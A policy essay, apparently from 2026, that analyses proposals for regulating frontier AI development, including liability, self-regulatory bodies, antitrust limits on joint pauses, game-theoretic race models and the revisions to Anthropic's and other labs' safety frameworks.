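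As an alternative to regulation, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that, as the leading AI developers, they could agree not to build superintelligence, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

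A voluntary pledge does no more than embarrass a rival that declines to make it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A company can also withdraw its own pledge. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee covering new models because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

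Sacks could answer that an agreement needs few signatories if only two or three companies are at the frontier. Such an agreement would work for a short delay. But the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has testified that foreign models are only four to six months behind American ones, so a longer pause by the leaders would let others overtake them.

Liability is a more serious alternative, because it also applies to the rival that declines. A company that skips a precaution pays if someone is hurt. Under strict liability, it pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Constantin notes that the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December. Liability needs no computation threshold, creates no queue, and leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the model best. In the two-developer example, skipping the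 test gains a developer 5 units. If skipping also adds more than 5 units to its expected damages, the developer will run the test whatever its rival does.

This stops working when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose that skipping a test saves $500 million and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the company ought to run the test. But if all its assets are worth $200 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is only $200 million and it gains by skipping the test. Thomas makes the general argument that a lab will discount a catastrophe whose damages it could not pay. Insurance could fill part of the gap, but he points out that private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner.

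So liability works better for ordinary accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, than for the catastrophes that frontier developers warn about. Congress could also combine liability with regulation. Sacks objects to an approval process that would supersede product liability, but Amodei's November outline would leave companies open to lawsuits, and the SAFE AI Act would combine testing with new liability.

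### A self-regulatory organisation

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, wants Congress to give the AI industry its own regulator, modeled on FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members. Brokers can't avoid FINRA's rules by staying out, because they must be members to trade.

For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computation, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum could serve as that organisation, funded by members' fees. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties, partly because the US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand such powers to private bodies.

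In Thomas's example, a lab whose new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must run further tests and submit the results before deploying it. If the lab deploys the model without doing so, the organisation can suspend the model and fine the lab. In extreme cases, the organisation could bar a company from operating. Rivals could not opt out of the rules, whereas they could during the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan. Thomas's proposal is uniform binding regulation, and the regulated companies would largely write the rules.

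The companies' role should make the rules better informed and quicker to change. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, and its government overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would let an AI body update its tests in the same way.

The members might write rules to suit themselves. Thomas acknowledges that an AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence, and proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He argues that outsiders could watch a dozen companies more easily than 3,000. But a dozen companies could more easily agree on a rule that hurts a new competitor. Thomas thinks new entrants have little to fear from compliance costs, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. That seems right for testing fees but is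 less clear for a compulsory delay, which would do the most harm to a company that is running out of money.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

FINRA's members can agree on standards without breaking antitrust law because Congress set up the arrangement, but AI companies that made a private pact would not have that protection. This became a pressing problem in June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

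Felstead explains that a joint pause could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause could count as one.

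Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might treat AI companies more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with them. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages.

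The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that decides for itself to pause after its model fails a safety test faces little legal risk, but nothing requires the others to pause. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, they may be making a per se illegal agreement. They could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause credible, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

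Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that guidance would not be enough, because it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing or prevent claims under state law. Its authors' organisation advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject, so they are hardly neutral. But they point out that antitrust concerns have kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from even discussing how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. All the members would like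 to stop distillation, so the legal fear appears to be real.

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff introduced that bill in July. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI if their sole purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes such dangers likely.

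The companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing beforehand, but would not need the department's approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase the risks overall. The announcement emphasises that the bill prohibits price-fixing and dividing up markets, but in the bill's text that clause applies only to sharing information and assistance. For agreements to slow down, the main protection is the exclusive-purpose requirement, and the public would not see the notices.

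If the bill passed, willing companies could presumably sign a contract with penalties for cheating, which would be better than a mutual promise. But a company that refused to sign would face no penalty and could use the delay to catch up. Felstead considers a statutory duty to stop at certain capability thresholds the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a duty would also bind a company that had refused to sign the contract.

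The antitrust exemption has opponents who otherwise have little in common. Sacks said the companies wanted antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had nevertheless tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

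### Too weak, or written by the wrong people

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he objects to letting the companies design the remedy. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would oblige competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way.

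Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf expects an outcome like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

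Amodei did ask governments to make evaluators compulsory, and his November outline has the government license outside testers, which answers part of the objection but leaves the question of pay. Under the October draft, labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by using government evaluators. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on independent organisations instead.

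The October draft also supports the complaint that the developers' rules are too weak. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). If the evidence of such a risk were unclear, the model could be released under Anthropic's draft but would have to wait under Schiff's MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release. Amodei's November principles are stricter than the draft, particularly on internal use.

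Other critics want to stop frontier development. On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

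If the plaintiffs won an order against all five defendants, none of the five could gain on the others by continuing the research. In that respect the order would work like a common rule, although it would not bind developers outside the case. It would also not require a regulator that the companies could influence. But a judge would have to decide, under a general law on business conduct, whether an entire line of research should stop, and a court seems unlikely to do that without much clearer direction from a legislature.

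### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on facts. Sacks's advice to slow down without a law works only if a developer can delay a model for, say, two months and keep its customers. His fixed-cost argument depends on the size of compliance costs relative to computing bills, and on whether the companies that a threshold exempts today will still be exempt in a few years. The case for liability depends on whether a developer could pay for the worst harm its models might plausibly cause.

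Karpf and Amodei disagree about whether an outside evaluator can stay independent of a company that pays it or might later hire it. Experience in other regulated industries is relevant to that question and to whether the largest firms end up steering the regulator. It is also relevant to the queues Sacks describes, since how long a model waits depends on how quickly an agency can test it and update its tests. The effect of every proposal here, including the lawsuit, depends partly on how soon developers in China, or anyone with a downloaded model, could match whatever the bound companies had agreed or been ordered to hold back.

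## When a common rule cancels the cost of safety

Suppose two AI firms share profits of 100 equally, and each can run a safety programme costing 10. Each firm that skips the programme raises the risk of an accident that damages the whole industry, which costs both firms an expected 7.5. If only one firm runs the programme, it ships later than its rival and its share of the profits falls from 50 to 30.

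This is an invented example. It works like the earlier one about two developers and a safety test, but because the profits are a fixed pool, it can also show what happens when the firms differ in size or a third one joins. One firm's profit looks like this:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 − 7.5 = 12.5 |
| Firm is unsafe | 70 − 7.5 = 62.5 | 50 − 7.5 − 7.5 = 35 |

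If the rival runs the programme, the firm earns 40 by running it too and 62.5 by skipping it. If the rival skips the programme, the firm earns 12.5 by running it and 35 by skipping it. Skipping earns the firm 22.5 more in either case, so both firms skip and earn 35, although each would earn 40 if both ran the programme.

The 22.5 gain from skipping safety is 20 in business that the firm wins or avoids losing, plus 10 in saved costs, minus 7.5 in accident losses that it inflicts on itself. Without the 20, the firm would still gain 2.5 by skipping safety, because it saves 10 and its rival bears the rest of the accident losses. So the fear of being undercut is the main reason to skip safety here, but a rule would be useful even if customers never switched firms.

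### Hockey helmets

Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) is the best-known account of this kind of problem. It begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, written after a hockey stick injured the brain of Teddy Green, a Boston player. One player told the magazine that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but that he did so "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed to wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that television viewers in Boston knew he still didn't.

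A column in the Taipei Times (2005) claims that hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. Schelling's article includes only the one player's remark, but that is enough to show the logic.

Schelling also noticed that a rule can change how a precaution looks to others. A player who wears a helmet may look timid, but not if his league requires it, as baseball does for batters. Investors may likewise think a developer has fallen behind if it alone delays a model.

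His analysis assumes that everyone is in the same position and that only the number of people who take the precaution matters. These assumptions fit helmets fairly well. AI developers differ in size, and the rule may not reach some of them, so the example needs some changes before it applies well to them.

### A race in which the rule costs nobody their place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

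If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they choose full safety.

Because every team cuts corners by the same amount, the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team were fully safe. A rule requiring full safety from every team would therefore prevent the disaster without changing the winner. This is the simplest form of the developers' argument. It works so well here because safety in this model can hurt a team only by lowering its place in the race, and because no team can escape the rule.

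The model suggests that disclosure laws could increase the risk of disaster. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so neither can respond if the other speeds up.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached the opposite conclusion with a model in which two firms can adjust their speed at every moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is above it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If a firm can hide its newest model for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so mutual restraint is harder to sustain. This setup seems closer to the situation of AI developers, who release models every few months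 and watch each other closely. The result is an argument for letting outsiders see models that developers use only internally.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that a firm's position in the race affects its caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position and to the opponent's behaviour. But the race was short, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the pattern came from analyses that were not registered in advance.

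### How large the penalty has to be

In the worked example, a rule requiring the safety programme has to make skipping it cost at least 22.5 on average. If the regulator catches 30% of violations, the fine must be at least 75, because 0.3 × 75 = 22.5. Both firms then run the programme, and neither pays a fine. Each earns 40, which is 5 more than it earned without the rule.

But 75 is more than the 62.5 that a firm earns by cheating on a safe rival. If the penalty is limited to that 62.5, either through a fine or by blocking the product, the regulator must catch at least 36% of violations. A regulator that must approve every model before release should find this easier than one that investigates afterwards, if its tests are good enough to find the problem.

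With a 30% chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million outweighs a gain of at most $300,000.

### How dangerous it is to skip safety

The accident loss of 7.5 was also an assumption. If each unsafe firm imposes an expected loss of L on every firm, each firm earns 50 − 2L when both are unsafe and still earns 40 when both are safe. The rule makes the firms better off only if L is more than 5.

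A firm that skips the programme saves 10 and gains 20 in business but loses L. If L is more than 30, each firm runs the programme out of self-interest, even without the rule. The developers' argument therefore applies when L is between 5 and 30. If L is below 5, the firms have no commercial reason to ask for the rule, and only the harm to other people could justify it.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reports three similar zones in a race model. In the model, teams develop AI over many rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, and the team that finishes first wins a large prize. An unsafe team avoids the cost of safety and works s times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy the strategy with the highest payoff.

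When the prize is near and cutting corners makes a team s times as fast, the teams do better if all of them are safe, as long as the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But they choose safety on their own only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between them. Above 78%, it changes nothing because the teams are already careful. Below 33%, it does harm by delaying benefits that were worth the risk.

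The 33% threshold is not a reason to feel reassured about AI, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. The threshold could be far lower if that harm were counted.

The right policy in the model also depends on how far away the prize is. When it is distant, teams live mainly on what they earn each round, and safe strategies usually win without a rule. Teams can even be too cautious, in which case closer monitoring lowers their average payoff. Developers who expect superintelligence within a few years presumably face a near prize. In that situation, monitoring does little if a team that is caught loses only its current earnings. In one set of simulations, the prize was worth 100 for each round of work, while the ordinary benefit was only 4. Unsafe teams dominated at a 60% risk of disaster, even with a 50% chance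 of being caught in every round. A regulator that can only take away a product's sales may therefore fail to deter a company racing for a much larger prize.

A law may sometimes be unnecessary. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, restraint is stable but permanent racing no longer is. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are stable because each firm does what it expects the other to do. In that case, a public agreement might lead both firms to expect restraint, and so to hold back, with little enforcement.

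This gives some support to Sacks's view that the leading developers could slow down without a law. The support is limited because the model has only two firms, and each can see what the other is doing. The firms also weigh a disaster only by their own lost profits, so a risk that would horrify the public could still count as "low" in the model.

### Why the safe firm loses business

In the worked example, most of the incentive to skip safety comes from the safe firm's share falling from 50 to 30. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But the size of the loss depends on what customers can see and how much being early matters.

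The economist Hayne Leland gave one explanation in his 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*. If buyers can't judge quality before they buy, they pay a price that reflects the average. A seller that spends more on quality can't recover the money, so it cuts quality or leaves the market. A minimum standard can help by keeping out the worst sellers. The problem is severe for safety testing of AI models, because a customer who tries two models for an afternoon learns almost nothing about which is more likely to help someone build a weapon.

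Leland's theory doesn't justify every standard. He found that an industry that sets its own standard will probably set it too high, which is a reason for caution about plans for a self-regulatory organisation. A strict standard can keep out cheaper competitors and raise prices. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that poor quality can drive out good, but showed that under other assumptions about sellers' costs, licensing is not always desirable.

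The blog Healthcare Economist reports that Leland thought certification would probably do better than licensing. With optional certification, buyers can see which products are good and still choose a cheaper one. That makes sense when the buyer bears the risk, but it does little to protect victims of a cyberattack who never bought the model.

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that pay a fixed cost for quality and then compete on price for buyers who can see that quality. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes its product more like the higher-quality firm's and intensifies price competition. The higher-quality firm already met the standard, but it improves further to restore some of the difference. Prices fall relative to quality, and all customers gain. Ronnen adds that the case for a standard is stronger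 if a better product also benefits other people, as safety products do.

A modest rule might push careful developers to do more than it requires. It could also reduce what they earn from being visibly safer than their rivals, which would give them less reason to ask for the rule.

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one of Ronnen's assumptions and reached the opposite conclusion about welfare. If firms compete on how much they produce rather than on price, a mild standard reduces total welfare. It isn't obvious which assumption suits AI, because developers advertise prices but a shortage of chips can limit how much they sell.

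*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which competition encourages safety. One developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The paper considers ordinary errors, like toxic replies or bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. These errors cost businesses money, so a business that reduces them lowers its costs and wins customers from its rivals. Competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

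In the worked example, a safe travel agency's share would rise above 50. The developer at the top of Tsoy's supply chain may still spend too little on safety, because it doesn't receive the full value of that work. This suggests that the competitive argument for regulation is weakest for faults that annoy paying customers and strongest for rare disasters that mostly hurt people other than those customers.

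The race models may also overstate how much a careful firm loses by coming second. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races, although several advanced AI systems might prosper side by side. If they did, the safe firm's share might fall from 50 to 45 instead of 30. Skipping the programme would then be worth 7.5, and a fine of 25 would be enough to offset that gain at the same 30% detection rate.

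### When the firms differ in size

Now suppose that one firm has an income of 85 and the other 15, before safety costs and accident losses. If the programme still costs each of them 10, it takes 12% of the larger firm's income and 67% of the smaller firm's.

Whether the smaller firm would still want the rule depends on how much it stands to lose from accidents. If each unsafe firm still imposes a loss of 7.5 on both, the rule raises the larger firm's profit from 70 to 75 and the smaller firm's from 0 to 5. But a firm with more customers probably has more to lose. Suppose instead that the 15 of losses each unsafe firm causes fall on the two firms in proportion to their incomes:

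| | No rule | Fixed cost of 10 each | Cost of 20% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger firm | 85 − 25.5 = 59.5 | 75 | 68 |
| Smaller firm | 15 − 4.5 = 10.5 | 5 | 12 |

With a fixed cost, the rule makes the larger firm 15.5 better off and the smaller one 5.5 worse off. The larger firm would gain even more if the smaller one gave up, which is how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs. When the cost is proportional to income, both firms gain, although they still spend 20 in total.

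The form of a safety duty therefore matters as well as its total cost. Unlike a test with a fixed price, a six-week wait costs each firm roughly six weeks' revenue. That puts it closer to the last column, except for a start-up that has little revenue and is spending its investors' money.

Exempting the smaller firm would spare it the 10 but turn it into an unregulated competitor.

### What the rule leaves out

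A rule that requires the safety programme may leave firms free to compete in other dangerous ways. Suppose the rule for the two equal firms doesn't limit how fast they train new models. If training faster takes 20 points of share from a slower rival and causes the same accident losses as skipping the programme, each firm gains 12.5 by speeding up. Both speed up, so each earns 50 − 10 − 15 = 25 instead of 40. The rule still helps, because each firm would earn only 20 if they raced and also skipped the programme, but most of the gain is lost.

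Gan (2026) makes this objection to the White House accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The accord calls for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The sooner a lab builds AI that surpasses human experts, the better its chance of leading the market. But faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

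Gan starts from a scenario in which the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research. It takes them 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab had to raise safety research to 25%, each would also raise capability research to 75%, leaving no computing power to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If a common rule also limited capability research, the chance would be 4%. Turning the accord's audits into law would make them binding without slowing anyone down.

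Gan envisions a severe speed limit. With safety research at its original 5%, the best common rule for the labs would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47%. Gould and Bostock estimated that Amodei's proposed 60-day wait would cause a delay of only about four months, measured over a somewhat different period.

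These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real chance of disaster. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the rivalry so that the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. As in the worked example, a lab races partly to win business and partly because much of the harm falls on others. Averaging over two ways of separating these motives, Gan attributes 65% of the extra risk from racing to the contest for business. His results also depend on how dangerous he assumes AI is. If he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe, the 65% falls to 44%.

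In Gan's model, the race can also end without a speed limit. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added, so they would all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Advocates of open models could cite this result, but releasing a model's parameters months after training it is very different from publishing every discovery immediately. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

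A rule can also leave out part of the supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a developer that builds a general model and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialists, the developer can spend less on safety because the specialists will have to make up the difference. The final product may then be less safe than it would have been without any rule. In a numerical example with three specialists, this was true of two specialists' products.

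When the standard covers both levels, the developer and the specialist can each rely on the other to do its part, and both can end up better off. Regulating only the uses of AI, and leaving frontier developers alone, could weaken the incentives of the companies with the most control over an AI model. Tsoy found no backfiring of this kind in his own economic model, which describes safety costs differently and includes competition among the downstream businesses, but it remains a possibility to guard against.

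### A competitor outside the rule

If a third firm joins and the three divide the profits of 100 equally, each starts with 33.3. With no rule and all three unsafe, each loses 22.5 to accidents and earns 10.8. A rule binding all three would raise each firm's earnings to 23.3.

Suppose that the rule binds only two of them, and that each of these loses x points of share to the third. A regulated firm then earns

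33.3 − x − 10 − 7.5 = 15.8 − x.

This is less than 10.8 when x is more than 5, so the two regulated firms would prefer no rule at all above that point. Five points is small compared with the 20 lost by the firm that was safe alone in the two-firm example.

If x is 5, the unregulated firm earns 35.8, more than three times what it earned before. The three firms' combined profit rises from 32.5 to 57.5 whatever x is, because there are fewer accidents, but the unregulated firm can take so much of it that the other two end up worse off. The public may still gain, since only one firm is unsafe instead of three, but it would gain less if the unregulated firm became more dangerous as it grew.

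Schelling's article uses k for the size of the smallest group that gains by restraining itself while everyone else carries on. In the three-firm example, k is 2 as long as each regulated firm loses less than 5 points of share. If the loss is larger, k is 3, and firms gain from restraint only if all three join.

He contrasts two agreements among shipowners. A group that shares the cost of a lighthouse can benefit even if other ships use the light for free. But if enough outsiders hunt whales without limit, no group of whalers can gain by limiting its own catch. Some AI safety measures are like the lighthouse. Developers can share the cost of designing a good test for dangerous abilities, and the test remains useful to them even if a rival contributes nothing. Slowing down is more like limiting the catch, because a rival outside the agreement can use the time to overtake the developers who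 slow down.

However, the outsider need not speed up in response. In Gan's model, when one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut their capability research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The leader's position is now easier to win, so they have less need to hurry and more to lose from a catastrophe. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Under other assumptions about the size of the prize, the rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

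## Does safety put an AI developer at a disadvantage?

In the two-firm example, a firm that ran a safety programme when its rival did not lost 20 percentage points of market share. No AI developer seems to have published a real figure for this loss, so the evidence is indirect. Competition has led companies to weaken some of their safety promises, though they have still taken some precautions despite it.

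### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It set out the safeguards Anthropic had to have ready at each level of model capability. If capabilities outran the safeguards, the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

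The pledge always had an exception, which Anthropic kept in a footnote. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, was much looser and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

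Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

| If a model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
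| help expert teams make new and far worse ones | Extend the same protections to more kinds of threat and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, which probably means security against theft by states |
| automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor the company's own insiders could misuse the model, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

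The first row is little burden to Anthropic, because it already had those protections and expected to meet its own recommendation. The right-hand column of the other two rows contains precautions that Anthropic would not promise to take alone. Anthropic withdrew a promise about stronger safeguards that it would need later, but Williams and Freund point out that it lowered none of its existing ones.

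Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. Its argument is therefore a forecast by people who know the business well, and the rewrite lists no customers or contracts that Anthropic had lost by being careful. A company that simply disliked being constrained could give the same reason.

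Part of the case for rewriting Anthropic's policy had little to do with rivals. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. He also thinks the highest security level on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, is not currently achievable. That difficulty does not depend on what rivals do, so a common rule would not remove it.

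Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies helped create the race they complain about. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund's analysis of the rewrite was milder, arguing that by its own logic, Anthropic should have been advocating more for strong regulation. Amodei's proposals from June onwards partly address that criticism.

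### When Anthropic would still wait

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

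If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

A developer that waits loses little market position if it has a clear lead, because no rival is close enough to take its business. It also loses little if all its rivals are careful, because they have paid for similar precautions. The appendix contains no promise about a close race against a careless rival, which is exactly the case for which the developers want a law. Its conditions follow the theory so closely that it is more persuasive evidence of what Anthropic believes about competition than a speech would be.

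Anthropic's old policy also depended on its rivals, but Williams and Freund explain that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if a competitor was careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its competitors are careful or far behind. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about other companies to tell which situation it is in. In those cases the default is now to go ahead, whereas before it was to be cautious.

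Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the same situations and promises. It adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which is reassuring but not a commitment. It also redefines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

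*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amendment to its share offering prospectus, that it had met that threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on any current model.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which came ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the reduction, and judge that it will not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition limits how far OpenAI can reduce its safeguards, but the limit depends on how protective the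 least careful developer is.

Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

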